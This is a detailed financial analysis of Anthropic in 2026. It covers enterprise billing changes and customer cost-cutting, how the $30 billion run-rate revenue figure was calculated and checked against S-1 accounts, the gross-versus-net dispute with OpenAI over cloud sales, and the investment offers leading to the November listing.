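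Anthropic's spokesperson defended the contract to Gizmodo, saying that every employee gets chat, Claude Code and Cowork, so a company doesn't have to decide in advance who needs which product. The spokesperson said usage is also pooled across the company, "so light users don't create waste and heavy users don't hit walls".

The point about light users is fair, at least where the company has made no commitment, because it no longer pays $200 for a programmer who hardly uses Claude that month. The claim about heavy users is weaker. Anthropic no longer sets their allowance, but they can still reach a limit set by their employer. Anthropic even shows administrators how many employees have reached a spending limit and how many days of use the company has lost as a result. "Pooled" is also a generous description, because the seats include no tokens to share. Employees share either credits the company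 has already bought or an invoice it will have to pay.

Spending limits address much of the complaint about unpredictable bills, but only for companies that set them. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeats an AI consultant's story about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The story is secondhand, and Axios doesn't name the client. At Opus 4.7's prices without caching, with four input tokens for each output token, that sum would buy about 56 trillion tokens. OpenAI's entire API would have taken about two and a half days to process that many at its late-March rate. The sum is a fifth of Anthropic's monthly revenue at the $30 billion annual rate it announced in April. An error on that scale is possible without a spending limit, but the story needs better evidence.

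### How companies responded

Many companies began to ration their own use of Claude and other AI tools. 404 Media obtained internal messages, emails and screenshots from half a dozen companies, including Atlassian, Adobe and Amazon, that were trying to control their AI costs. At least one company's AI spending had tripled to more than $15 million a month. Adobe was ending unlimited access to Claude, and some companies had cut off certain models.

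404 Media attributes the higher costs both to rapid adoption and to usage-based billing. Employees were using agents more, so tripled spending doesn't mean that prices tripled. For example, a company that uses twice as many tokens at a price 50% higher spends three times as much.

Uber's experience shows how hard it is to separate the two. Its chief technology officer said the company had used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months, mostly because of Claude Code. Willison finds this unsurprising because Uber set the budget in 2025, before coding agents were good enough for so many programmers to rely on them. Uber's chief operating officer, Andrew Macdonald, raised a more serious concern for Anthropic when he said it was hard to link heavy use of Claude Code to more useful features for Uber's customers, which made the spending harder to justify.

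Microsoft began cancelling Claude Code licences for its own engineers, partly to save money, according to reporting by The Verge that Willison cites. It also wanted the engineers to use its own coding tool. Willison takes the Microsoft and Uber cases as signs that Anthropic had found a price that customers disliked but would pay. Uber's spending over its planned amount fits that explanation better than Microsoft's cutbacks do.

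Matt Rogers, chief executive of the technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models was "existential". Anthropic was more exposed to that risk than most of its rivals because it depended heavily on business customers. But it was still gaining them in the spring. In April it passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from Ramp, a corporate card provider.

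### OpenAI's change to Codex

OpenAI made a similar change to Codex in the month Anthropic released Opus 4.7. OpenAI had previously priced Codex by the message, so a short question could count as much as a long one. On 2 April it switched to pricing by the token for individual subscribers, smaller businesses and new enterprise customers. On 23 April it did the same for existing enterprise customers, according to the OpenAI price page that Willison quotes.

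OpenAI states Codex prices in credits, not dollars. Willison converted them, and they appeared to match the API prices exactly. By the end of April, a new enterprise customer therefore paid API prices for both companies' coding agents and could no longer avoid usage-based billing by switching between them.

Anthropic let existing customers keep their old seats until renewal. This could give them most of a year to prepare, but it also meant that some learned of the change only when they came to renew. OpenAI moved its existing enterprise customers to the new billing three weeks after new ones.

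Individual subscribers to both companies still got far more usage than they paid for. In the 30 days to late May, Willison's $100 OpenAI plan covered $980.37 of Codex usage, even though OpenAI now counted that usage in tokens. Both companies therefore charged businesses much more than individuals for the same work.

OpenAI also raised the price of its best model that month. GPT-5.5, released on 23 April, cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4.

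Anthropic ended its old 10% to 15% discount, but both Anthropic and OpenAI still gave some large customers discounts. The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending* reports that Anthropic was strict about discounts once customers had used up the tokens they had bought, and that OpenAI saw an opportunity to be more flexible. A company whose employees used more tokens than planned could therefore find OpenAI cheaper when its Claude bill was rising fastest.

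## What did "$30 billion in annualized revenue" measure?

The $30 billion was Anthropic's recent sales scaled up to a full year. Sales of about $2.3 billion in four weeks were enough to reach that rate. Its later accounts show revenue of $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 and $11.6 billion in the second, which is consistent with the claim. But 80% of that revenue came from usage charges, and many customers could have cut their usage at any time.

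### The announced figures

Anthropic made the claim on 6 April, in its announcement of the computing deal with Google and Broadcom: "Our run-rate revenue has now surpassed $30 billion". Run-rate revenue is another name for annualized revenue.

Anthropic itself published most of the figures from around that date, and Willison (2026) quotes its statements from February, April and May. The March figure comes only from outside reports, with Galileo Research (2026) putting it at $19 billion to $20 billion and crediting Sacra and other sources. The July figure comes from Bloomberg, according to Axios' *Anthropic's revenue run rate reportedly surpasses $65 billion pre-IPO* (2026). In *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion Run Rate*, Ehsan (2026) calculated the September figure and took the October one from Anthropic's amended filing.

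| Date | Run-rate revenue | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | About $9 billion | Anthropic |
| 12 February 2026 | $14 billion | Anthropic |
| March 2026 | About $19 billion | Outside reports |
| 6 April 2026 | More than $30 billion | Anthropic |
| May 2026 | More than $47 billion | Anthropic |
| End of July 2026 | More than $65 billion | Bloomberg |
| 30 September 2026 | About $71 billion | Ehsan's calculation |
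| 31 October 2026 | About $81 billion | Anthropic |

How sharply the run rate rose from $19 billion to $30 billion depends on when in March it was $19 billion. If it grew by a steady percentage between 12 February and 6 April, it passed $19 billion around 5 March. If it was still $19 billion at the end of March, it rose by more than half in about a week, which is hard to believe.

SemiAnalysis estimated Anthropic's run rate at about $44 billion in May, according to a Galileo Research memo dated 2 May. That is close to Anthropic's own figure of more than $47 billion, which it announced on 28 May.

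### The formula

In May, Karen Kwok of Reuters Breakingviews reported how Anthropic calculates the figure, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter. Willison (2026) quotes Kwok's description, which amounts to this:

**run-rate revenue = metered sales in the last 28 days × 13 + monthly subscription income × 12**

Thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, almost a year. A likely reason for choosing 28 days is that they always contain four of each weekday. Calendar months vary in length and number of working days, which would matter to a company whose customers mostly use its product at work.

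Anthropic confirmed the formula on 10 November in the second amendment to its S-1. Ehsan describes the same two parts and multipliers. The amendment explains the October 2026 figure, so Anthropic could in principle have calculated the April figure differently. But Kwok reported the formula less than eight weeks after the April announcement, and there is no sign that Anthropic changed it in between.

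Suppose Anthropic had $1.85 billion of metered sales in the 28 days before the announcement and $0.5 billion of monthly subscription income. These numbers are invented, though the split between them is close to the one in Anthropic's accounts:

- **Metered sales:** $1.85 billion × 13 = $24.05 billion
- **Subscriptions:** $0.5 billion × 12 = $6 billion
- **Run-rate revenue:** about $30 billion

Because sales from the 28 days are multiplied by 13, each additional $100 million of metered sales in that period adds $1.3 billion to the run rate. In the secondhand story, a client without spending limits spent half a billion dollars in one month. Willison points out that this would add $6 billion to annualized revenue. With the multiplier of 13, it would add $6.5 billion, even though the client would presumably not repeat the mistake.

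The Next Web's *Anthropic’s revenue run rate tops $65bn, a source says* objects that a run rate "flatters the most recent, fastest month". That is true if the reader takes the figure for a year's revenue. But as a measure of current sales, the figure is slightly low when a company is growing quickly, because the formula averages over four weeks. According to Amodei, sales roughly tripled in the first quarter. At that pace, sales on the last day of the four weeks would be about 18% above the average for the period.

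### Why a year's revenue was much lower

Anthropic ended 2025 at a run rate of about $9 billion, but its revenue for the year was $4.585 billion, according to Rijo's account of the S-1. Both numbers can be right, because the company sold much less in the spring of 2025 than in December. The gap was proportionally wider a year earlier. *Private Company Research Note*, which compiles press figures, lists a run rate of $1 billion for December 2024, and the S-1 gives revenue of $386 million for that year.

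The table shows revenue by quarter under standard accounting rules and the yearly rate each quarter implies. The figures for the first and last quarters of 2025 come from subtracting the other published totals.

| Quarter | Revenue | Revenue × 4 |
|---|---|---|
| January–March 2025 | $0.376 billion | $1.5 billion |
| April–June 2025 | $0.787 billion | $3.1 billion |
| July–September 2025 | $1.382 billion | $5.5 billion |
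| October–December 2025 | $2.040 billion | $8.2 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.731 billion | $18.9 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.555 billion | $46.2 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $16.956 billion | $67.8 billion |

Anthropic's revenue in the twelve months to the end of March 2026 was $8.94 billion, less than a third of the $30 billion in annualized revenue announced in April.

### Do the accounts support the claim?

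The technology writer Ed Zitron was extremely sceptical of the $30 billion figure, according to Willison, and others dismissed Anthropic's figures because they came from the company itself. Willison replies that Anthropic published them in announcements of its funding rounds, where lying to investors would be securities fraud, and that it knew the real numbers would come out when it filed to go public. The accounts in the S-1 are stronger evidence than this argument. The point about securities fraud fits the February and May figures better than the $30 billion figure, which appeared in April in an announcement about computing capacity.

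Multiplying a quarter's revenue by four gives roughly the annual rate of sales in the middle of that quarter. By this method, Anthropic's annual rate was $18.9 billion in mid-February and $46.2 billion in mid-May, about 2.4 times as much. At steady percentage growth, sales would have multiplied by about 1.56, the square root of the full increase, by the start of April, halfway between those dates. That gives an annual rate of roughly $29.6 billion, very close to the $30 billion Anthropic announced.

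First-quarter sales provide another check on the $30 billion figure. A run rate of $30 billion requires about $2.3 billion of sales in 28 days. If those were the last 28 days of March, the other 62 days of the quarter brought in the remaining $2.4 billion. That is a yearly rate of about $14 billion, which matches the rate Anthropic announced on 12 February.

Neither test proves the figure, because the published accounts give no monthly revenue. These two invented patterns both add up to the first quarter's $4.731 billion:

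| | January | February | March | March × 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast growth | $1.00 billion | $1.40 billion | $2.33 billion | $28.0 billion |
| Slow growth | $1.40 billion | $1.60 billion | $1.73 billion | $20.8 billion |

The fast pattern is much more likely than the slow one. If growth had been slow, the $30 billion claim in early April would have been more than 40% too high, unless sales jumped in the first days of the month. Slow growth would also put January sales at $1.4 billion, a yearly rate of almost $17 billion, which is well above the $14 billion that Anthropic announced in mid-February. The company would then have had to understate its sales in February, when it was announcing a funding round and had good reason to report a high number, and overstate them in April.

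The quarterly accounts for 2026 are unaudited, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The run rate has had even less scrutiny. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026), Anthropic calculates it from internal data that no outside party has verified and warns that actual revenue may differ materially. Comparing the run rate with the quarterly accounts also can't settle whether Anthropic should count sales through cloud companies in full, because doing so would raise both numbers.

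### How quickly the revenue could fall

The measure's main weakness is that it extrapolates a year of revenue from four weeks of usage. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that usage-based sales supplied 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, and that much of its revenue came from customers without long-term commitments. The usage-based share was nearly the same over the first nine months, for which Sacra gives $26.3 billion of usage revenue (79%) and $6.9 billion of subscription revenue (21%).

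Some analysts, including one in an interview with Morningstar, call the figure ARR, which usually stands for annual recurring revenue, a term software companies use for subscriptions. A company that sells one-year subscriptions can be fairly sure of its income for the next few months, but an API customer can halve its bill overnight by switching to a cheaper model or turning off an agent. The same analyst wanted to know how much of their usage Anthropic's customers had committed to by contract.

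The S-1 shows that at the end of September, Anthropic had $13.8 billion of contracted revenue it had not yet recorded because it still had to deliver the service. That is about ten weeks of sales at the run rate of $71 billion. Some of those contracts may run for several years, so the amount due in the next year could be smaller.

A fall in usage would also take time to appear in the run rate. In the invented example, suppose that all metered customers cut their usage by 20% on the same day. The run rate would eventually drop from $30 billion to about $25 billion. After one week, however, it would still be almost $29 billion, because three-quarters of the 28-day period would predate the cut.

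Large customers add to the risk. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the five largest accounted for about 25% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If they had the same share in April, they contributed an average of about $1.5 billion each to the $30 billion. One of them could switch suppliers, as Retool did during the outages of early 2026.

Anthropic may also choose to end some sales. It estimated that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found were breaking its rules, and the run rate can include their payments. Those percentages of $30 billion would be $1.5 billion to $2.1 billion.

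The formula assumes that prices as well as usage will stay the same. Price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). That is about 5% of the second quarter's revenue. Increased use of Claude more than offset these reductions, but a run rate calculated in June would not have accounted for the lower prices.

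Anthropic also warns that holidays can affect the figure, because many people stop working. The 28 days to the end of 2025 included Christmas, so the $9 billion starting point may have been a little low, which would make growth to April look slightly faster than it was. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, mentions claims that usage is also weaker in the third quarter, when many customers take their summer holidays. Revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, but Mowshowitz attributes this more to stronger competition and to users' dislike of several Claude models, including Opus 4.7.

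There is good evidence that customers were staying and spending more. The number who had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year rose from more than 950 in September 2025 to more than 11,900 a year later. Anthropic also reported net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure normally compares a group of existing customers' current spending with the same group's spending a year earlier, counting those who left as zero, so 900% means that the group's spending had grown about ninefold. However, the figure describes the past year, and customers who were free to increase their spending so quickly are also free to reduce it.

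As a forecast, $30 billion turned out to be far too low. Anthropic recorded $28.5 billion of revenue in the second and third quarters alone. In November it warned investors that growth in its run rate would slow, possibly sharply.

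## Should sales made through cloud companies count in full?

US accounting rules allow Anthropic to count the full price of Claude sold through a cloud company, which raises its revenue only modestly. Amazon and Google kept about 16 cents of each dollar of these sales in 2025. Deducting their share lowers Anthropic's revenue for that year by about 8%, and lowers its April 2026 run rate from $30 billion to about $27.7 billion. OpenAI put the overstatement at $8 billion, a figure that is hard to reach without also deducting the cost of running the model.

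### A $100 sale

Suppose a company spends $100 on Opus 4.7 through Amazon Bedrock, enough for 10 million input tokens and 2 million output tokens at list prices. Amazon collects the money, but Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and Amazon's commission as an expense. This is called gross reporting. Under net reporting, Anthropic would record as revenue only what is left after the commission.

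OpenAI reports some of its partner sales net. When a customer buys an OpenAI model through Azure, Microsoft's cloud, OpenAI treats Microsoft as the main provider and records only its own cut, about 20 cents per dollar, according to *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (Patience, 2026).

Anthropic keeps a much larger share of each sale made through a cloud company than OpenAI does, although Patience calls the two companies' transactions economically similar. Anthropic pays the clouds a commission of 16 cents on the dollar and keeps 84 cents, from which it pays for computing. OpenAI gets 20 cents, presumably because Microsoft pays for the computing and keeps the rest.

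The table shows three ways to record the same $100 Bedrock sale. The $40 for computing is a rough figure. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues estimated Anthropic's margin on running its models at a little over 60% in spring 2026, and slightly less on Bedrock.

| | Gross | Net of commission | Amazon as main provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's revenue | $100 | $84 | $44 |
| Computing | −$40 | −$40 | Amazon's cost |
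| Commission | −$16 | Already deducted | Already deducted |
| Left for Anthropic | $44 | $44 | $44 |

Anthropic ends up with $44 either way, so the choice affects ratios based on revenue but not profit itself. Rijo reports an operating profit of $974 million for the second quarter of 2026, which is 8.4% of revenue as Anthropic reports it. If revenue excluded the clouds' commission, the same profit would be about 9.1% of it.

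Anthropic also lists the commission under sales and marketing, not as a direct cost of the sale. That makes its gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs, look higher. In the example, the margin is 60%, but it would be 44% if the commission counted as a direct cost.

### Principal or agent

Under the US revenue standard, ASC 606, a company that controls a product or service before the customer receives it is the principal and must report revenue gross, meaning the full sale price. If it only arranges for someone else to supply the product or service, it is an agent and must report net, meaning only its fee or commission. For example, a builder who sells a $500,000 house through an estate agent records $500,000 of revenue and counts the commission as an expense, while the estate agent records only the commission as revenue.

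It is harder to tell who controls a service than who controls a house, so the standard lists three signs of control, none decisive on its own: who is mainly responsible to the customer for the service, who sets the price, and who bears the risk of unsold stock.

On price, Anthropic has a strong case, because its own price list covers all three cloud platforms.

Anthropic is also mostly responsible for the service, because it is the legal seller on Bedrock. But Amazon runs the model there, so the customer depends on both companies for a working service.

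The third sign is the least favourable to Anthropic. Software has no stock, and the nearest equivalent is computing capacity that someone must pay for before customers arrive. On Bedrock, Amazon carries much of the risk that this capacity will go unused.

Together, the signs make Anthropic's treatment reasonable. OpenAI considers net revenue more accurate, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*. Accounting professor Francine McKenna says in the same article that neither approach is necessarily wrong. She says two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions, depending on their customer contracts and the case they make to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

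Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues write that OpenAI recently made an arrangement with Amazon like Anthropic's. If OpenAI is also the legal seller there and sets the price, the same test could require it to report its Amazon sales in full while still reporting its Microsoft sales net.

The SEC's review doesn't seem to have changed Anthropic's method. The confidential draft of its filing gave 2025 revenue of almost $4.6 billion, and the public version gives $4.585 billion. A switch to net reporting would have lowered the figure to about $4.2 billion. This is only modest support for Anthropic's method, because the SEC doesn't certify that a company's accounting is right.

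### How much the clouds kept

Long Yue relays Reuters' figures for sales through Amazon and Google, which come from the draft. The table combines these figures with Anthropic's total revenue. The cloud sales for 2023, 2024 and 2026 come from multiplying the two columns before them.

| Period | Total revenue | Share sold through clouds | Sales through clouds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 11% | About $5 million |
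| 2024 | $386 million | 32% | About $124 million |
| 2025 | $4.585 billion | 47% | About $2.16 billion |
| January–June 2026 | $16.286 billion | 48% | About $7.8 billion |

The 2026 share comes from the public filing, as reported by EconoTimes. It covers all cloud companies' marketplaces, so it probably includes Microsoft. If it does, the share sold through Amazon and Google alone may have stopped rising or fallen.

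Usage charges brought in about $3.8 billion in 2025 and subscriptions $789 million, according to 金融界's *近半AI创收系于亚马逊与谷歌，招股书揭示估值2万亿美元的Anthropic“云计算大厂依赖症* (2026), another account of the draft. If everything sold through Amazon and Google was metered, the two companies handled about 57% of Anthropic's usage revenue, compared with 47% of its total revenue.

Reuters calculated that Anthropic paid the cloud companies about $351 million in distribution fees for 2025, or roughly 16 cents per dollar of cloud sales. That is an average, and one company may charge more than the other. At the same rate, the fees for the first half of 2026 would be about $1.3 billion.

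### What net reporting would change

Without the $351 million, Anthropic's 2025 revenue falls from $4.585 billion to $4.234 billion, or by 7.7%. The same percentage off the April run rate gives:

**$30 billion × 47% × 16 cents per dollar = about $2.3 billion**

**$30 billion − $2.3 billion = about $27.7 billion**

This assumes that the clouds' share of sales and their average fee were the same in April as in 2025. The assumption about share is fairly safe, since it was 48% over the first half of 2026. The fee is less certain, because Amazon's terms appear to change at higher sales levels and Anthropic's sales had grown a great deal. Microsoft's fee could also differ from those of the other two clouds.

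A person familiar with Anthropic's finances gave Axios a similar estimate, saying that switching to net reporting would reduce the company's revenue by about 6% to 10%. That would lower a $30 billion figure to between $27 billion and $28.2 billion.

Anthropic's growth would look almost the same if it subtracted the clouds' fees from its revenue. Reported revenue rose 11.9-fold between 2024 and 2025. If the clouds also charged 16 cents per dollar in 2024, revenue after their fees rose 11.6-fold. The two figures differ because the clouds' share of sales grew in 2025. That share barely changed in early 2026, so gross reporting can't explain much of the rise from $9 billion to $30 billion.

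### OpenAI's charge

In a memo to staff on 12 April 2026, six days after Anthropic announced its $30 billion run rate, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, called the figure "inflated", according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). The Verge published the memo. Dresser objected to accounting that included "grossing up rev share with Amazon and Google", as quoted in the newsletter Savvymonk, and put the overstatement at roughly $8 billion.

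That would have left Anthropic's run rate at $22 billion, behind OpenAI's, which Gizmodo put at around $24 billion and Savvymonk at $25 billion.

Anthropic had no immediate comment. Reuters reported in June that OpenAI had also told investors that the method inflated Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. According to Long Yue, Anthropic replied that it followed established accounting rules and reported gross revenue because it was the principal in these sales. That reply answers the charge that the method was improper, but leaves open how much difference it made.

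At 47% of the total, cloud sales made up about $14.1 billion of the April run rate. The size of the overstatement depends on how much of each of those dollars belongs to the clouds:

| Deducted per dollar of cloud sales | Total deduction | Anthropic's run rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 cents (commission only) | $2.3 billion | $27.7 billion |
| 35 cents (about level with OpenAI) | $4.9 billion | $25.1 billion |
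| 56 cents (commission and computing) | $7.9 billion | $22.1 billion |

OpenAI's $8 billion figure requires deducting about 57 cents from each dollar of sales made through cloud companies. Commission alone is far too small to account for that. At 16 cents per dollar, it would total only $4.8 billion even if Anthropic had made every sale through a cloud company.

The last row is very close to OpenAI's figure, so OpenAI may have deducted computing as well, though the match could be a coincidence. The 40 cents for computing is an outside estimate. If it already includes the commission, the deduction falls to about $5.6 billion and Anthropic's run rate to about $24.4 billion. Also, Dresser's complaint was about revenue sharing, a term that would not normally cover computing costs.

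One argument for deducting both is that OpenAI's 20 cents from an Azure sale presumably excludes the cost of computing, so treating Anthropic's Bedrock sales the same way would exclude it too. This argument works only if Amazon is the real provider of Claude on Bedrock. If Anthropic is the provider, Amazon's machines are one of its costs, like the servers it rents for its own API, which nobody suggests subtracting from revenue. The second view is more convincing because Anthropic is the legal seller, so $2.3 billion is a better estimate of the effect than $8 billion.

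Morningstar's *OpenAI, Anthropic Highlight Revenue Gains as IPO Hype Builds* points out that run rates are easy to attack because private companies disclose little about how they calculate them. In April, outsiders had neither Anthropic's formula nor the cloud companies' share of its sales, so they couldn't have checked either company's number.

### Which company was larger?

After subtracting the cloud companies' commission, Anthropic's April run rate was $27.7 billion, still about 11% above the $25 billion reported for OpenAI. But only Anthropic's figure was adjusted, and OpenAI's left out most of what customers paid for its models through Microsoft.

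Axios made the same one-sided adjustment later in the year, when Anthropic's run rate was above $65 billion and OpenAI's above $40 billion. After taking 6% to 10% off Anthropic's figure, it found Anthropic still $19 billion to $21 billion ahead and concluded that accounting couldn't explain the whole gap.

An October report showed how much the other adjustment matters. Axios and other outlets had reported in September that OpenAI's annualized revenue was $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) put it at $50 billion by OpenAI's usual method. The higher figure came from information OpenAI had shared with investors, who wanted a number they could compare directly with Anthropic's. To produce it, OpenAI had to "gross up" its partner sales, a practice Dresser had criticised in April when Anthropic used it.

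Counting partner sales in full added 40% to OpenAI's revenue, while counting them net takes about 8% off Anthropic's. The effects differ because the two companies keep different shares of their partner sales. If OpenAI keeps 20 cents of each dollar, the extra $20 billion corresponds to $25 billion of partner sales, of which OpenAI had been counting $5 billion.

The two methods give different answers about the autumn. Anthropic's run rate at the end of September was about $71 billion:

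| Method | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Partner sales in full | $71 billion | $70 billion |
| Partner sales net of the partner's share | About $65.5 billion | $50 billion |

Customers spent about the same amount on each company's products, but Anthropic kept more of the money. It had to pay for the computing behind its cloud sales from its share, so its lead in the second row comes partly from a difference in who pays that cost.

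There is no comparable gross figure for OpenAI in April. If partner sales had added 40% then too, its $25 billion would have been $35 billion, well above Anthropic's $30 billion. The percentage may have been lower, since OpenAI had only recently begun selling through Amazon, but 20% would have been enough to match Anthropic. By April, Anthropic had probably passed OpenAI in revenue kept after commissions, but customers may still have been spending more on OpenAI's products.

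## What were the $800 billion offers, and did later results support them?

In mid-April 2026, several investors offered to buy new shares in Anthropic at a valuation of about $800 billion or more, but the company held off on accepting. The offers valued Anthropic at about the same multiple of annualized revenue as the February round. Investors paid a higher price in May and a still higher one when the shares listed in November, so a buyer at $800 billion would have made a large gain on paper. Revenue growth since April has made that price much easier to defend, but Anthropic made an operating profit in only one of the first three quarters of 2026.

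### The April reports

Business Insider published the first account on 14 April, citing people familiar with the matter. According to American Bazaar, it reported that venture capital firms had made multiple offers in recent weeks valuing Anthropic at $800 billion. Bloomberg followed a day later. In *Anthropic attracts investor offers at US$800 bil valuation*, Mascarenhas, Torrence and colleagues wrote that several offers could value the company at about $800 billion or higher, and that Anthropic had so far resisted them. Their unnamed sources said the talks were early and could still fail, and one said Anthropic hadn't ruled out raising money in the coming months. Anthropic declined to comment.

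The investors had approached Anthropic. Business Insider called such bids preemptive, meaning an investor makes an offer before the company has started looking for money, often to get ahead of rivals. It said fashionable start-ups often receive these bids and turn them down.

An offer is weaker evidence of value than a completed sale, because an investor can usually withdraw until both sides have signed. Investors normally check a company's accounts before signing, and in April almost nobody outside Anthropic had seen its accounts. Bloomberg also named no investors and gave no amounts or terms.

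An offer's terms matter as much as its valuation. Suppose an investor puts in $10 billion at a valuation of $800 billion, with the right to be repaid before ordinary shareholders. If another company later buys Anthropic for $400 billion, the investor still gets the $10 billion back, while an ordinary shareholder who paid the same price loses half. An investor with that protection can offer a higher valuation.

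Reports like these also single out the most eager bidders. One fund willing to invest $1 billion at an $800 billion valuation doesn't show that Anthropic could have raised $30 billion at that price. Several offers near the same figure are better evidence than one, though the bidders may have known about each other's offers.

### Trading in existing shares

People could also buy Anthropic shares from employees and early investors. Caplight, a marketplace for shares in private companies, valued Anthropic at $688 billion in April, up 75% in three months, according to American Bazaar. That implies about $393 billion in January, close to the $380 billion valuation in the February round. The $800 billion offers in April were 16% above Caplight's figure.

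Other reports that spring put Anthropic's implied value on Forge, a competing marketplace, at about $1 trillion, 45% more than on Caplight. The two figures may come from different weeks, but a gap that wide would be very unusual for a listed company.

Very few shares change hands on these marketplaces. Most holders of a private company's shares either don't want to sell or need the company's permission to do so, so a few eager buyers can push the price up far. If 0.01% of Anthropic's shares sold at a price that implied a $1 trillion valuation, the buyers would have spent only $100 million, which wouldn't show what anyone would pay for the rest.

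Other features of these markets push the price down. Buyers had no published accounts, they might not be able to resell for years, and ordinary shares lack the protections that investors get in a funding round. An outsider can't tell which effect is stronger at a given moment, so the $688 billion and the $1 trillion are both poor estimates of the whole company's value. But they suggest that demand for the shares had risen sharply since February, which fits the reports of offers.

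### Value divided by revenue

Investors often compare young companies by their multiple, which is valuation divided by annualized revenue. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), a research note from June, gives Anthropic's multiple in May as 20.5 and OpenAI's as 26 to 34, depending on the revenue estimate used. The table shows multiples for the other dates, calculated the same way.

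| Price | Valuation | Run-rate revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February round | $380 billion | $14 billion | 27 |
| Anthropic, April offers | $800 billion | $30 billion | 27 |
| Anthropic, May round | $965 billion | $47 billion | 21 |
| Anthropic, November listing price | About $1.5 trillion | $81 billion | 19 |
| OpenAI, spring 2026 | $852 billion | $25 billion | 34 |

Between February and April, the valuation and annualized revenue both rose 2.1-fold. The investors who offered $800 billion therefore valued each dollar of sales about the same as those who had invested two months earlier. If the $800 billion excluded the new cash, it should be compared with February's pre-money valuation of $350 billion, which was 25 times annualized revenue. On that basis, the offers were slightly more generous than February's.

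Growth usually slows as a company gets larger, so investors tend to pay less per dollar of revenue for a big company than for a small one growing at the same rate. Anthropic's growth had sped up instead, and keeping the multiple at 27 was a bet that much of that speed would last. By May investors had become more cautious. They valued Anthropic at $965 billion, while a multiple of 27 on its annualized revenue of $47 billion would have made it worth about $1.27 trillion.

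OpenAI's multiple in the table is higher than Anthropic's partly because Anthropic counts sales through cloud companies in full and OpenAI doesn't. If OpenAI had counted revenue Anthropic's way and the total had been $35 billion, the high end of what is plausible for April, its multiple would have been 24, a little below Anthropic's.

PitchBook also lists Databricks, which sells software for managing data, at about 25 times its revenue, so a multiple of 27 wasn't an outlier. But the same kind of investors set all these prices during the same boom, so comparing these private valuations can't show whether they were all too high.

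### What a multiple leaves out

A revenue multiple doesn't reflect a company's costs. Two companies that each have $30 billion of annual revenue and a valuation of $800 billion both have a multiple of about 27, even if their profits are very different. If one keeps 40 cents of every dollar as profit, it earns $12 billion a year, and a buyer pays 67 times its annual profit. If the other keeps 5 cents, it earns $1.5 billion, and a buyer pays 533 times its annual profit.

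This is a smaller problem for a conventional software company, which spends very little to serve one more customer. Anthropic pays for computing every time someone uses Claude. In the first quarter of 2026, just before the offers, its computing costs were about 72% of revenue, based on totals that Franzen and Rijo report from the S-1. The remaining 28% was not enough to cover salaries, marketing and the cloud companies' commission.

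The bidders may have seen some of these numbers, but the public had not. In April, a reader could divide $800 billion by $30 billion and compare the result with February's ratio, but could not tell whether Anthropic was making or losing money on each dollar of sales.

### From $800 billion to the stock market

On 29 April, Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Weighs Funding Offers at Over $900 Billion Valuation* (2026) reported that Anthropic had begun considering a new round at an even higher valuation, more than $900 billion. The talks were again at a very early stage, and the company hadn't accepted any offers.

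This time a deal followed. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised $65 billion in the last week of May at a valuation of $965 billion, including the new money, and passed OpenAI's valuation for the first time. Without the new money, the valuation was $900 billion, an eighth above the $800 billion offered in April.

Anthropic's existing shareholders benefited from waiting. Raising $65 billion at a pre-money valuation of $800 billion would have diluted their ownership by 7.5%, compared with 6.7% in the May round. The difference was worth about $7.5 billion at the May price. Anthropic had raised $30 billion in February, so it had enough cash to wait.

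Anthropic submitted draft listing papers on 1 June and published its S-1 in October. On 17 November, its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) proposed to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. A day later, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 and raised the number of shares to 980 million. Existing holders sold about 24 million of those, and the company sold the rest for $79.4 billion before the banks' fees.

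Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) cites an Axios estimate that $83 a share valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion. The estimate is fully diluted, meaning it also counts unissued shares that employees and others have a right to receive. That valuation implies about 18 billion shares, so the offering covered roughly 5% of the company.

The shares have swung widely since they began trading on 19 November:

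| Date | Price | Approximate value, fully diluted |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, listing price | $83.00 | $1.5 trillion |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | $2.0 trillion |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | $1.8 trillion |
| Following week, low | $73.85 | $1.3 trillion |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | $1.9 trillion |
| 4 December, high | $124.17 | $2.2 trillion |
| 4 December, 9:47 a.m. | $114.44 | $2.1 trillion |

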